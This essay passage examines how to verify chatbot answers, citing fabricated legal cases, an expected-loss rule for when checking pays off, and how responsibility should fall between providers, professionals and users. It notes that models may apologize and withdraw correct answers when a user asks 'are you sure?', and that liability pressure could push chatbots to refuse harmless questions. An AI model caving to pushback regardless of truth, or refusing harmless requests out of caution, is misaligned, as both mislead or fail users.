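Comparing several separate answers is a better way to check a doubtful answer than asking the chatbot whether it is sure, as Farquhar and colleagues found. Mata's lawyer asked roughly that question and got a reassuring reply about a case that did not exist. The question gives the model no new information about the case. The context already includes the false citation, and the same weights that produced the citation also produce the reply.

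A chatbot's retraction is not reliable evidence that its first answer was wrong. People often ask "are you sure?" because they think the other person is wrong, and a model trained on human text and human preferences may respond by apologizing, whether or not its answer was right. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 answers are right, and the user questions every one. If the model backs down on 30% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, it will withdraw 24 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Two-thirds of the retractions would then be mistakes, even though the model is twice as likely to back down when it is wrong.

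These percentages are invented, and some models surely do better. Asking "are you sure?" can also help indirectly if it prompts the chatbot to search the web or redo a calculation. The new evidence is then in the page or the working, so it makes more sense to ask for those. "Find the court's own copy of this decision and quote the paragraph" is a much better request, as long as someone then opens the copy.

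### When a check is worth the trouble

Nobody can check everything, and a user who tried would lose most of the benefit of having a chatbot. As a rough rule, a check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal this, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a lawyer's brief has ten citations and each has a 2% chance of being fake. The chance of at least one fake is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If a fake would cost $10,000, as in the Massachusetts case, and a lookup would nearly always reveal it, the expected loss is about $1,800. Looking up ten cases takes perhaps half an hour. Even if the judge and the opposing lawyers would miss most fakes, the check is a bargain.

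Chatbots may be most useful for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Someone who half-remembers a novel can check a suggested title by reading the blurb, and anyone can check a solution to an equation by substituting it back in. A fairly high error rate is tolerable for such questions.

Other errors take much more work to find. Nadia Hicks of the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs a free lookup tool for legal citations, sorts legal mistakes by what would catch them. The tool can catch a case that does not exist. If the case is real but doesn't support the point, someone has to read it. Finding out that a later court has overturned a case requires a specialised database, usually a paid one. And only a lawyer who knows the client would notice that a brief gives up an argument it should have kept, a mistake even the strongest models sometimes make. As models improve,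 a smaller share of their errors is likely to be nonexistent cases, which are the easiest to catch.

Omissions are probably the worst case. A saver could confirm every sentence in a chatbot's answer about pensions and still miss a deadline that the answer never mentioned. In the formula, d is close to zero for this kind of check, however carefully it is done. The only protection is an independent account of the whole subject, such as an official guide or an adviser, and anyone who plans to read the guide anyway might as well start there. The same is true of claims that something does not exist, such as a claim that no court has ever ruled on a question.

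### Who should do the checking

AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that courts have held whoever files a document responsible for it. This seems right for lawyers, who charge for their judgement and have access to legal databases. Their clients and the judge also depend on them. It would be odd if lawyers could avoid responsibility for a brief because software drafted it, and the same goes for consultants or scientists who sign a report.

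A rule to verify everything is harder on people without a lawyer, who make up most of Charlotin's cases. They may not know that a chatbot can invent a court decision, and would struggle to tell whether a real one supports their argument. A patient who asks about a drug has the same problem. Telling these users to verify everything amounts to telling them not to use the product, and companies do not advertise it with that restriction.

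Providers can often prevent an error with less effort than users can. A company can build one tool that checks whether cited cases and papers exist, sparing millions of users from looking them up. The company also decides how friendly the chatbot sounds, whether it searches before answering, and how readily it says it doesn't know. Small print telling users to check important information does not meet the company's responsibility to prevent errors, because warnings had little effect in the experiments. A button that checks the answer would be better, though only about half of the people offered one used it.

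A provider can't know how much harm a mistake would do, because it doesn't know whether someone wants a list of court cases for a novel or for a judge. If it were liable for every false statement, it would have good reason to make its chatbot refuse many harmless questions. A sensible division would make providers responsible for errors that software can detect, such as references to nonexistent sources, and professionals responsible for making sure that real sources support what they sign. Ordinary users would still be exposed to errors that neither they nor the software can easily detect, and for medicine, law and money it is hard to see a substitute for a qualified person.

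The case for holding providers responsible is strongest when the victim never used the chatbot. Ashley MacIsaac did not ask Google's system for a biography and had no chance to check the one it gave to others. *New sources of inaccuracy* distinguishes hallucinations from human misinformation partly because the system has no intent to deceive. The fact that nobody at Google meant to mislead anyone does little to weaken the case for responsibility, since a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty brake without having wanted a crash.
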